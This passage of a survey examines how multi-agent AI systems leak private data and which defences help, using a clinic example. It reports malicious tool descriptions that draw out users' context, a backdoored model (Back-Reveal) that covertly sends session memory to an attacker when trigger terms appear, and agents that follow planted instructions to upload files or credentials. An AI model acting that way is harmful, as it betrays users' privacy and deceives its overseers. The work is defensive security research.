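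For the theft to succeed, the agent must choose the tool and copy its context into the arguments, and the tool's code must send those arguments to the attacker. Jia and colleagues tested only the agent's part, relying on earlier work for the code. They measured how often agents chose the tool when the attacker wanted the user's request, the conversation history or the list of installed tools.

| Model | Aim: user's request | Aim: conversation history | Aim: list of tools |
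|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 92% | 89% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 67% | 85% |

Qwen3-8B scored highest partly because the researchers had developed the attack on it. Once one of these models chose the tool, it usually disclosed almost everything. The arguments it passed to the tool scored 0.91 to 0.99 for the user's request and 0.85 to 0.94 for the history, where 1 is an exact copy.

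Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose a malicious tool in 22 of 100 trials, with a score of 0.77 for the copied text. The lower rate may be due to the number of tools available rather than a more resistant model. Claude Code had 20 tools to choose from, while the simulated users in the main tests mostly had a handful, and the researchers found that the attack was less successful when there were more legitimate tools.

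Four detectors missed 97% to 100% of the malicious tool descriptions, which looked like normal documentation. When the attack aimed to steal the user's request, two versions of Llama 3 8B trained to resist prompt injection chose the malicious tool 8% and 10% of the time, down from 43% for the original model. Jia and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the models becoming worse at using tools in general. This explanation is hard to judge because the original model picked the correct tool only 18% of the time even without an attack.

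Restricting outbound traffic may not help, because a user who installs a tool has usually approved its server as well. The arguments an agent passes to the tool also don't have to look strange, since agents in AgentLeak often gave tools more private data than the tools needed, without being encouraged to.

### A model trained to leak on cue

An attacker can also train a model to leak data. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes one such attack, called Back-Reveal. The attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model (trains it further on chosen examples) and publishes it as a specialist assistant, such as one for people caring for a relative with Alzheimer's. The model behaves normally until a question contains certain everyday terms from that field. It then reads the session memory, where the agent software keeps details such as the user's name and location. It sends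 these details to the attacker's server in what looks like a search for documentation, while still giving the user a helpful answer.

Zhang and Pei tested three models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, in three subject areas. The backdoor activated on 94.3% to 98.8% of questions containing the trigger terms. On 5,000 general questions, it activated by mistake 0.1% to 1.2% of the time, and at most 0.3% if the trigger required two or more terms. These mistaken activations could expose the backdoor. Scores on a standard chat test fell by less than 1%, so a buyer's ordinary quality checks would probably not reveal it.

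GPT-5 wrote 2,500 training examples for each of 50 combinations of terms, or 125,000 per subject area. The researchers mixed in normal examples to preserve the model's usual behaviour. Training took only about eight hours per model on four A100 data-centre chips. Fewer examples may be enough, since an earlier study that Matsuoka cites planted harmful tool use with at most 500 malicious examples.

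All the user profiles were synthetic, and the tools ran in a sandbox. The study counted a leak when the model issued a memory request followed by an outbound request. The paper also estimates that an attacker could collect about 7.8 of 10 personal details over five turns by steering the conversation, if the user answered every question. No real users took part, and putting the paper's own success rates into its printed formula gives at most about 6.5 details. Matsuoka considers the study strong evidence that the attack is feasible, but not that such models are common.

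The two filters in the tests, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, checked search results, so neither inspected the outgoing request that contained the data. Zhang and Pei recommend auditing those requests and separating the ability to read memory from the ability to send data out.

### When the sink belongs to another agent

In all three experiments, the same agent held the data and made the outgoing call. A multi-agent system can split those jobs between agents, which removes some risks and adds others.

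If one agent reads a malicious page and another makes web requests, the second may receive only an instruction to open an address, so like OMNI-LEAK's notification agent, it has no suspicious text to examine. Anthropic warns of a related problem, in which a main agent trusts a subagent's report more than a raw tool result because the report seems to come from within the same system. With link previews, the component that sends the data is not a model, so training can't make it better at detecting attacks.

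A malicious tool can receive only the information that reaches the agent using it. If the clinic's scheduling agent used a malicious calendar tool, the attacker would get Ms Marques's diabetes diagnosis, but only because the coordinator had forwarded it unnecessarily. Limiting each message to what its recipient needs would reduce the loss.

Back-Reveal is harder to transfer to the clinic's system. Its training examples taught one agent to read memory and then send a request, but the clinic gives those abilities to different agents. A backdoored records agent would have to get the coordinator to pass the data on. If every agent ran on the same backdoored model, however, a topic mentioned in one message might activate the backdoor in each agent that read it. Zhang and Pei trained their models to respond to trigger terms anywhere in the context, including the models' own earlier replies, but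 did not test messages between agents.

### What restrictions on outbound traffic cost and miss

A system can block outbound traffic by default and allow only listed destinations. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on Kubernetes (software that manages programs across many servers), does this by naming each permitted host. Exceptions require approval and go through a proxy, an intermediary that inspects the traffic. Such lists can still be long. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents in restricted environments, used a list of 205 domains adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web.

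Software outside the model has to enforce the list of permitted tools. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) put such a list in the prompt, and models still chose forbidden tools in up to 37% of tasks designed to encourage this. A proxy that hid the forbidden tools prevented this and added less than two milliseconds per request. Rahman and Kim similarly found that a confidentiality rule in the prompt stopped reworded attacks only if it was broad enough; a narrower rule let 48.8% of them through.

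The main drawback of defenses against data theft is that they can make the agent less useful. Rahman and Kim's allow-list stopped every attack in their tests, but such a list also blocks legitimate traffic to unlisted sites. Zhang and Pei consider allow-lists impractical for general search tools, which need to reach sites nobody has listed in advance. Rahman and Kim also stopped every attack by having a component without access to the secret read the web pages, which kept 90% of the agent's usefulness. A filter that searched outgoing text for the secret was less reliable because the model could disguise the secret.

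An allow-list also fails when the attacker can read data at an approved destination. In January, Willison (2026) described such a case in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only certain domains, including Anthropic's own API. PromptArmor planted instructions and an attacker's account key in a file. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the API was on the list.

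Anthropic concluded that approving a domain means approving every function it offers, including uploads to strangers' accounts. It added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credentials. The proxy blocks those uploads, but a company would need a similar check for every approved service that lets outsiders open accounts. Public tables and support tickets can expose data in a similar way, even when no request leaves the organisation's network.

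Approved sites can also redirect a request elsewhere, so OpenAI checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation. ChatGPT automatically opens an address only if an independent index of the public web already lists it, since such an address is unlikely to contain a user's secrets. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls this a significant improvement, though small amounts of data can still leak through the choice of which known addresses ChatGPT opens.

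A person can decide whether to allow requests to other addresses. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes either showing users the information that would be sent and asking them to confirm, or blocking the request. Approval works less well when requests are frequent. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't measure how many approvals were mistakes. A sandbox that denied network access by default cut the number of prompts by 84%.

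Approval is also weak protection when the attacker has deceived the user. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, an employee fell for a phishing email and gave its instructions to Claude Code. Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic argues that only limits on outbound traffic and file access would have reliably stopped this.

The clinic could allow the messaging agent to send only to email addresses in its patients' charts. That would block messages to strangers, but it would also block referrals to specialists, and an attacker who had registered as a patient could still receive Ms Marques's chart. A receptionist who saw the recipient and the full text might notice that the chart was someone else's, at least when the clinic wasn't busy. To catch this automatically, the software would need a record of whose chart the text came from. That information may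 be lost when a summary passes through several agents, unless the system has labelled the data.

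## Trust models that decide whom an agent may obey

Multi-agent frameworks commonly let agents act on each other's messages without checking them. In Paul and Nandy's example, a compliance agent reads a tool result containing an instruction to approve every request. The agent sends an approval to the orchestrator, which forwards the approval without another check because it trusts the compliance agent's output.

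OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, includes two related weaknesses in its list of the ten main risks for agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes them as insecure communication, where an attacker can fake agents' messages, and identity and privilege abuse, where agents reuse, extend or leak access they have inherited. Signing messages would help against fakes, but it would not stop an agent from misusing access it really has.

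A system can decide whether to act on a message based on the message's origin or the sender's identity, permissions or reputation.

| Basis of trust | Question it answers | How the clinic could check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent sent this? | A signature on every message |
| Origin | Who first asked for this? | A record that leads back to the receptionist or to a calendar note |
| Permission | May this agent cause this action? | A list, kept outside the models, of what each agent may request |
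| Reputation | How has this agent behaved before? | Ratings from earlier jobs |

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) divides the field into six models. A claim is an agent's description of itself, and a brief is a credential, usually from a third party, that backs up such a description. Proof includes signatures, tamper-evident logs and evidence that a computation ran as stated, so it can support either identity or origin. Constraint means technical limits on what an agent can do, and stake is a deposit that an agent forfeits for misbehaving. The sixth model is reputation, in its usual sense. The paper concludes that no single model is sufficient and that proof and stake should guard the most consequential actions. It compares designs but doesn't test them.

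### What a signature establishes

In the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A), each agent publishes a card that lists its abilities, address and login method. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation for a toolkit that supports the protocol, calls the card a client's only source of truth about a remote agent. Anyone who could alter the card could redirect requests to another server or remove the login requirement.

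The publisher can therefore sign the card. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the signing software first puts the card into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or order don't affect the signature. The client then fetches the signer's public key and checks the signature. In AG2, signing and checking are both optional, and developers have to switch each on separately.

A signed card protects an agent's description but not the messages the agent later sends. An early version of the A2A specification requires servers to authenticate every request, but leaves it to developers to decide how clients obtain their credentials. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* recommends signing each message as well, because an encrypted connection does not protect a message waiting in a queue.

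Suppose the clinic adopts this advice. The software around the records agent holds a secret key *k*, and the other agents' software has the matching public key *K*. For each message *m*, the records agent's software computes a signature

*s* = Sign(*k*, *m*)

and the coordinator's software accepts the message only if Verify(*K*, *m*, *s*) succeeds. The check fails if somebody changes a word on the way or if a program without the key writes the message. This would have stopped He and colleagues' attacker, who altered messages in transit, unless the attacker also had the key.

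Suppose the records agent runs on a model with a backdoor, like those Zhang and Pei trained. When asked about Ms Marques's follow-up, the agent gives the length of the visit and her email address, then adds that the clinic must send her full chart to an outside address. Its software signs the reply, as it signs everything the agent writes. The signature check correctly succeeds, because the records agent did send exactly that text. But neither *k* nor *m* contains information about why the agent wrote it or whether the agent is allowed to order an email.

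The other bases of trust would lead to different decisions. A permission list that allowed the records agent to answer questions but not to order emails would block the instruction. An origin record would show that the receptionist had never asked for the chart to be sent anywhere. Reputation would favour trusting the records agent, since it might have answered thousands of earlier questions correctly.

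Permission checks are less helpful when a stranger's calendar note has led the coordinator to ask for the chart. The request carries the coordinator's valid signature, and the coordinator has permission to ask for charts. The only reason for the records agent's software to refuse would be that the request originated in the stranger's note.

An agent's identity is an even weaker basis for trust when the agent is outside the clinic. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that a client using A2A cannot see the other agent's model, memory, tools or plans. Requiring signatures would not have stopped the malicious research assistant in Unit 42's session smuggling demonstration, because it could have signed all its questions. A draft that an individual submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, therefore treats which agent acted and whether it was authorised as separate questions.

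Signatures are still useful, because permissions and logs depend on knowing who sent a message. Hu and Rong consider A2A well suited to organisations that know all the participants and can restrict their access. They think it is much weaker in open networks and does little about prompt injection in either setting.

### Tracing an instruction to its source

An origin record must survive every handover between agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows how easily the record can disappear. CaMeL is a design for protecting a single agent from injected instructions. One model plans the work using only the user's request, and a second model processes untrusted text but does no planning.

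When each agent in a team had its own CaMeL, a few attacks still succeeded, all in the same way. One agent read untrusted text and included some of it in the instructions it wrote for another agent. The second agent's planning model then treated those instructions as trusted. In one task, a user wanted to send two people feedback on their websites, and one site contained an instruction to send somebody a malicious link.

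The study then gave the agents separate channels for instructions and data, so that text from a website could never arrive as an instruction. No attacks succeeded after that. Both versions failed at some legitimate tasks because their plans were fixed in advance, and the separate channels added further restrictions.

Protecting the plan does not protect the values used in it. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked it to give his daughter access to the house, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker added text to that message to substitute another ID, and the system followed its plan but gave the wrong person access. At the clinic, an attacker might similarly change the address a reminder is emailed to without changing the plan to send it.

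Another approach is to have the person sign the request. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google, PayPal and others introduced for purchases by agents, attaches a signed record called a mandate to each transaction, showing what the user authorised, such as a spending limit. The receptionist could sign a mandate for one email to Ms Marques about her appointment, and the email program could reject anything else. A compromised coordinator could not produce a mandate for sending the chart. But as Hu and Rong point out, a mandate proves that the user authorised an action, not that the agents reasoned correctly, so an email with the wrong appointment time would still get through.

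It is harder to establish where text came from than where software came from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares agents with web browsers, which also load new code as they work. A browser usually loads a script from an explicit address that it can check, but an agent may combine a chart, a calendar note and a colleague's reply into one sentence that has no single source.

It may be easier to trace an instruction's origin after an agent has acted on it. In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) record an agent system's inputs, goals, reasoning, actions and messages as a graph. An investigator can start from a suspicious action, trace it back to the text that prompted it, then trace forward to see what else that text affected. The researchers reconstructed four staged attacks this way. The clinic could use this method to learn how a chart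 had leaked, but only after the leak.

### Ratings and deposits

A clinic that deals with unfamiliar agents may know little about them beyond their reputation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes reputation, an agent's public record of reliability, from trust, the private threshold a delegator sets before assigning a particular task. The clinic might let a well-rated translation agent handle directions to the building but not test results. The paper also warns that an agent can inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk work.

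Hu and Rong list other ways to manipulate ratings. An operator can invent customers who praise its agent, give a discredited agent a new identity, or have the agent behave well until a valuable job comes along. Even a deserved reputation offers little protection if the agent later reads a malicious page.

Ratings are probably even less reliable for detecting theft. Nearly all the successful attacks in Lan and colleagues' experiment left a normal-looking answer, so a satisfied user might have rated the agent highly. Putting a good score in the prompt could also do harm, because the agents in Xu and colleagues' experiment generally disclosed more when told to trust the recipient.

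Deposits have a similar problem, because somebody has to detect the theft before the operator loses any money. If *p* is the chance of detection, *D* the deposit and *G* the gain from stealing, an operator who cares only about money is deterred when

*p* × *D* > *G*

If a theft had a 5% chance of being detected, deterring a thief from stealing a chart worth $100 to them would require a deposit of more than $2,000. Hu and Rong add that deposits don't deter attackers who are willing to lose them, and that the penalty comes after the damage.

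ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, combines these ideas in public registries of identities, ratings and independent checks on agents' work. Hu and Rong count the checks, which can be backed by deposits, among its strengths. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), using data from three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, found no confirmed public deployment of the registry for these checks, which left users with identities and ratings but without the stronger evidence that checks would provide.

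### The agent that unlocked a door

Mandatory access control puts permissions in rules that agents cannot change or waive. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, a version for agents. They define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set needed for the user's request, and count messages between agents as actions.

One demonstration of the problem used a smart lock. A user installs a web-browsing application from an outside source, and the application includes a search agent with malicious instructions in its system prompt. The search agent has no access to the lock, but when the user asks for an ordinary web search, it broadcasts a request to unlock the front door. The trusted agent that controls the lock then opens it. The lock agent is a confused deputy because it wrongly treats the search agent's request as authorized.

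Instructions hidden in a search result could make a benign search agent send the same request, so the attack did not require a malicious application. Ji and colleagues' proof-of-concept attacks also worked on the standard version of AutoGen and on a system based on MetaGPT, where agents message each other directly.

SEAgent labels every tool by how sensitive it is and every agent as either trusted or "unfiltered", meaning unverified. For each request, it builds a graph of which users, agents, tools and databases have passed information to which others. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the path leading to it with a set of rules. The rule for the smart lock is

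deny tool *b* if a path leads from agent *a* to *b*, *a* is unfiltered, and *b* is more than low sensitivity

The rule applies even when the path goes through other agents, so the search agent gains nothing by asking the lock agent to act for it. The rule also does not depend on how the request is worded. In the demonstration, SEAgent blocked the unlocking and warned the user.

This was a case study because Ji and colleagues found no large set of tests for attacks between agents. Their main security results come from tests on single agents and assume that the labels are correct. SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39.1% to zero on AgentDojo, and from between 50% and 80% to zero on tests with instructions planted in a database.

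SEAgent also depends on complete rules, because it allows any action that matches no rule. If a trusted agent's model contains a backdoor, the agent keeps its trusted label, and the smart-lock rule does not apply to it.

Ji and colleagues tested how well multi-agent teams worked on 30 travel tasks and 30 mortgage tasks.

| Measure | Travel, without SEAgent | Travel, with SEAgent | Mortgage, without SEAgent | Mortgage, with SEAgent |
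|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals achieved | 72.0% | 74.2% | 52.5% | 63.1% |
| Tokens per task | 4,711 | 3,181 | 5,199 | 3,172 |
| Time per task | 45.9 s | 44.4 s | 29.7 s | 34.0 s |

Checking the rules took only three to six milliseconds on average. But the researchers switched off the labels and enforcement for these tests because a language model was simulating the tools, so the table doesn't show how often the rules would stop a team from doing legitimate work. The savings in tokens came from SEAgent's memory system, which gives agents only the parts of earlier conversations they need.

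On single-agent tasks, the rules caused only two false alarms. In both, an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false alarms but also give attackers a way in, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

The clinic would have this problem with every booking. Another of SEAgent's rules blocks sensitive actions that follow from unfiltered outside content. If the clinic labelled its calendar search as a source of such content because strangers write in the notes, the rule would stop a note from causing a chart to be emailed. It would also stop Ms Marques's reminder, because her appointment time came from the same search. The clinic could label a separate search that returned only free times as trusted, but this would work only if the scheduling agent didn't also read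 the notes during the same request.

### Fourteen attacks on six agents

Paul and Nandy combined several kinds of check and measured each one separately. They attacked their system by 14 routes, with 50 attempts for each:

- Three went through the user's input, by overriding the orchestrator's instructions, imitating a system message or changing the task partway through.
- Four went through tools, using poisoned documents, responses from outside software, altered data formats or tool descriptions.
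- Four went through messages between agents. A compromised agent could plant instructions in its reply, write at such length that the recipient lost its own instructions, imitate a system message or request work from agents outside the plan.
- Three manipulated the orchestrator, so that it sent work to the wrong agent, combined answers wrongly or failed to stop.

The table shows the share of attempts that made an agent act outside its permitted scope. The prompts against unauthorised requests stayed in place throughout.

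| Additional defence | User input | Tools | Messages | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with an origin record | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters between agents | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools restricted by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitor for unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

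Each defence worked best against a particular kind of attack, which is a good reason to combine them. Restricting tools stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but injections through tools still succeeded 34% of the time. An agent can evidently do harm within its role. For example, the clinic's messaging agent could email a chart.

The result for signed messages is puzzling because a compromised agent's software would sign a reply containing planted instructions like any other, so a signature check should accept it. Without extra defences, that route worked 36% of the time. With signing, it can't have worked more than about 11% of the time, because the average for the four message routes was 2.8%. Paul and Nandy attribute the improvement to injected text being unable to forge a signature, which doesn't explain this case. The origin record may have made the difference,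 but they tested it only together with the signatures.

It is also strange that the filters had no effect on messages. They checked all text passed between agents for instructions and limited its length, which should at least have reduced the attacks that relied on very long replies.

Paul and Nandy report that all four defences together cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting each category by its number of routes gives about 3.2%, so the reported 4.2% may be slightly too high. The defences added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second job, and the filter's instruction detector wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. They don't report how many legitimate tasks the protected system completed.

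This evidence covers only one six-agent system running on models from 2024, so it is a small basis for a general claim. The researchers revised failed attacks to get past the agents' prompts, but then used the same set against all four defences without adapting it to any of them. They acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better, and cite a review in which such attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences. The remaining 4.2% success rate is therefore closer to a best case for the clinic than to a rate it could expect.

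### An attacker with the signing key

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) separated signatures from permissions more clearly. The system had a supervisor, a researcher that retrieved documents, a validator that approved or rejected tasks, and an executor that could change a database of email records. The validator and researcher ran on Gemma 4 31B, while the supervisor followed a fixed program. Safin, Zisad and colleagues wrote 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe.

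Before acting, the executor could require a signed token that was valid for one task and could be used only once. It could also check the requested action against a separate policy that specified what the system was allowed to do with each resource. For the main attack, the researchers replaced the validator with a program that held the signing key and approved everything.

| Executor's checks | Unsafe tasks carried out |
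|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Signed token | 100% |
| Separate policy | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

Safin and colleagues conclude that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". The result follows almost by definition, because an attacker with the key can sign anything, and a correct policy blocks whatever it forbids. The experiment still usefully confirms that the policy works after the validator has failed completely. It also helps explain why signing could be so effective for Paul and Nandy but have no effect here. Signatures stop attackers who lack a key, and Safin and colleagues did not test such attackers.

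The researchers derived the policy in the main tests from the same labels they used for scoring, so it could not be wrong. They then wrote a second policy without the labels, and it also blocked every unsafe task. However, the same team wrote both policies and all the tasks, whereas a clinic's managers would have to write a policy before knowing what tasks the agents would get. The team also compared the two checks only once, on 60 tasks.

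In another attack, the researcher agent retrieved a document containing a fake approval. The validator treated the approval as suspicious, so no unsafe task went ahead, even with the executor's checks off. But the fake approval also led the validator to reject 59% of the safe tasks. It still rejected 49% with the checks on, because the executor's checks cannot restore a task that the validator has rejected.

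Adding another model to remove fake approvals before they reached the validator lowered this to 7%. The validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, up from none, but the executor's policy blocked them. The fake approvals were easy to spot and the attacker did not adapt, so a subtler document might lead the validator to approve unsafe tasks more often. It would not affect the policy, which does not take the document as input.

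### Permissions that nobody thought of

These results favour fixed permissions outside the model, but somebody has to anticipate which requests will be legitimate. Suppose the clinic forbids the scheduling agent from asking the records agent for anything. The rule would then block a sensible request, such as asking whether a patient uses a wheelchair in order to book an accessible room. If the clinic instead lets the scheduling agent ask any question about a patient, an attacker who steers that agent can use it to get the same information.

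*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that permissions are harder to set for agents than for ordinary software. The developer of a phone app knows roughly what it will do and can list its permissions before anyone installs it. An agent's task depends on what its user asks and may change as the work proceeds. The paper therefore calls for permissions that adapt to each task, with formal checks that they enforce the intended limits. However, a model that translates the receptionist's request into such permissions has to interpret it, and could misunderstand her. According to the paper, checking that a policy matches what people intended is an open research problem.

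Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) raise the same difficulty in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They ask how to apply least privilege, the principle of granting only the permissions a task needs, when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action. The draft requests comments and offers no answers yet. It had received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference talk. NIST's proposed project would initially exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so it might not help the clinic decide what to tell an insurer's agent.

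Hu and Rong suggest making checks stricter as the possible harm increases, so the clinic would not have to check every calendar search as strictly as a transfer of medical records. An agent could search public information with few checks, but would need signed requests for small, reversible changes and much stronger evidence for serious ones. The most critical actions would also require a person's approval. Every agent would have only the permissions it needed, whatever the level of risk.

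The messaging agent's risk level is harder to assign, because sending a reminder and sending a chart are the same action with the same tool. A rule based only on who is asking and which tool they request must allow both or block both. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examined eleven real attacks on agents and classified six as failures of least privilege but all eleven as failures to control where information went.

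## Trust models that restrict where data may go

Information-flow control can treat a reminder and a stolen chart differently because its decisions depend on the data being sent. Software outside the models labels the data, keeps the labels attached through every step and checks them before the data reaches a sink.

### Two rules from the 1970s

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, trace the approach to work on secure computers. Bell and La Padula (1973) set a secrecy rule that sensitive data must not flow to a destination without authority to receive it. A program that has read a secret file therefore can't write to a public one. Biba (1977) applied the opposite rule to trustworthiness, so that unreliable data can't influence an action that requires reliable data. Denning (1976) generalized such rules by assigning every value to a security class. The classes form a lattice, an ordering in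 which any two classes have a lowest class that is at least as high as both.

A system can apply both rules by giving each value *x* a label with two parts, its confidentiality *C* and its integrity *I*:

λ(*x*) = (*C*(*x*), *I*(*x*))

When an agent reads several items, anything it writes afterwards may depend on all of them. With simple levels such as public and confidential, the combined label takes the higher confidentiality and the lower integrity:

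(*c*₁, *i*₁) ⊔ (*c*₂, *i*₂) = (*c*₁ ⊔ *c*₂, *i*₁ ⊓ *i*₂)

Before a sink acts, the software makes two checks, where ⊑ means "no higher than":

*C*(data) ⊑ *C*(sink) and *I*(sink) ⊑ *I*(data)

The sink must have clearance for data this confidential, and the data must be at least as trustworthy as the sink requires.

Decisions need labels too. If an agent emails a dietician only when a chart mentions diabetes, the email reveals the diagnosis even if its text never mentions it. Girrens and Wang's system therefore adds the label of a branch condition to every step that depends on that condition.

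### The clinic with labels

Suppose a stranger writes a note on the booking form asking for Ms Marques's chart to be sent to an outside address. The clinic uses two levels of each kind.

| Item | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist's request | Public | Trusted |
| Stranger's note | Public | Untrusted |
| Ms Marques's chart | Confidential | Trusted |
| Records agent's reply to a request prompted by the note | Confidential | Untrusted |
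| What the email program accepts | Public only | Trusted only |

The scheduling agent repeats the note, so its reply is untrusted. The coordinator mistakes the instruction for part of the receptionist's request and asks for the chart in a message that is also untrusted. The records agent then reads the diagnosis, so its reply is as confidential as the chart. The messaging agent writes the email. Although the note has fooled every agent, the software in front of the email program refuses to send the email because it fails both checks.

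Rewording untrusted text does not change its label, because the label is separate from the text. In OMNI-LEAK, a weaker agent's summary seemed to hide the signs of an attack from a stronger agent. With labels, that summary would have stayed marked as untrusted, however innocent it sounded.

These checks apply only when data leaves the system, so the scheduling agent could still receive a diagnosis it doesn't need. To prevent that, the clinic would have to give each agent its own clearance and check it before sending that agent data.

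The drawback is that the software blocks legitimate messages even when there is no attacker. Once the coordinator has read the records agent's reply, the software treats the coordinator's whole context as confidential, along with everything it then writes, including "Tuesday at 10:40". It therefore blocks Ms Marques's reminder just as it would block the stolen chart, a problem researchers call label creep.

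Labels that list the permitted readers are more precise. When an agent combines two items, only people on both lists may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an assistant that answers Alex's email. After the assistant reads one message that Alex and Priya may see and another that Alex and Marco may see, only Alex may read its reply, so the assistant can't send Marco the sales figures from Priya's message.

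If the chart's readers were the staff and Ms Marques, her reminder would pass the confidentiality check. But if the coordinator had booked another patient earlier in the same session, only the staff would be listed as readers of both patients' charts, so the coordinator could email neither patient. The strangers' notes in the calendar would also make the reminder fail the integrity check, as they would under SEAgent's rules.

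A common compromise for tools that send data out is to require only one of the checks. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, allow a message if the agent decided to send it in a trusted context, or if every recipient may read the data. Under this rule, an injected instruction such as the stranger's note can't cause a leak, but a misaligned coordinator that had read only trusted text could still send a chart to anyone.

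### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

Label creep is less of a problem if the planning agent never reads the text that would restrict it. CaMeL separates a planning model from a reading model, following the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. The pattern quarantines the reading model by giving it no tools.

CaMeL (2025) turns the user's request into a program before any tool runs. The quarantined model can extract a date from an email, for example, but can't change the program. Each value has a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy for using those records. Girrens and Wang point out that such policies can express more than simple levels can, but that the protection then depends on people writing each policy correctly.

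*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that plans one step at a time. When a tool result would make the planner's context more restricted, the software stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The clinic's coordinator could have the email program send "time 1" to "address 1" without seeing either. If it needed information from the hidden text, it could send the quarantined model a question whose answer had to fit a fixed format, such as a date. It could also open the variable, but its context would then take on the variable's label.

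Hiding data from the planner works best for what Costa and colleagues call data-independent tasks, in which the same sequence of actions is right whatever the data contains. Sending a reminder is a data-independent task, but completing everything on a to-do list is not, because the planner has to know what is on the list.

FIDES stopped every injection on AgentDojo when its policy checks were on. With the checks off, every planner in the study was vulnerable, including FIDES, so hiding text was not enough on its own. FIDES with the checks on completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both ran on GPT-4o, and 16% more when both ran on o1.

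*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL and FIDES as designs that first write code to solve the task, which lets ordinary program analysis check the plan. This description fits CaMeL better than FIDES, which chooses its next step after each result.

### Planning around the rules

The planner in FIDES isn't given the policies, so it can break them unnecessarily. In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planner the labels and rules that apply. Before opening a variable, the planner must give a reason and list the tool calls it expects to make next.

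Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text, which relabels it as trusted. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the user mistakenly endorses text containing a planted instruction, the agent could carry out that instruction without asking for approval.

| Agent, running on o3-mini | AgentDojo tasks completed without human approval |
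|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Labels, but no hidden variables | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 compared with 36.8 across the benchmark) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies exaggerated the drawbacks of labels. Those studies compared protected agents that could not ask for permission with unprotected agents that did not need it.

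Prudentia's results on AgentDojo rest on the untested assumption that people would reject every harmful request. On WASP, a test for agents that browse the web, injections diverted unprotected agents in 15% to 61% of cases and never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But the user's tasks in WASP were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the planner never had to open untrusted text.

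### Checking the whole plan first

Girrens and Wang's SPA deals with attacks that are stored in memory and take effect later. Suppose a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number, and on Tuesday asks it to pay the invoice. SPA stores the invoice with its labels and shows Tuesday's planner only a description of it. The planner writes a complete plan, and software checks every flow in that plan before any tool runs. If the plan fails the check, SPA ends the request without letting the planner try again, since repeated attempts might eventually produce an unsafe plan that passes.

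They tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo and on a version that spreads each task over several requests. Each row of the table covers 949 attacks.

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed with no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

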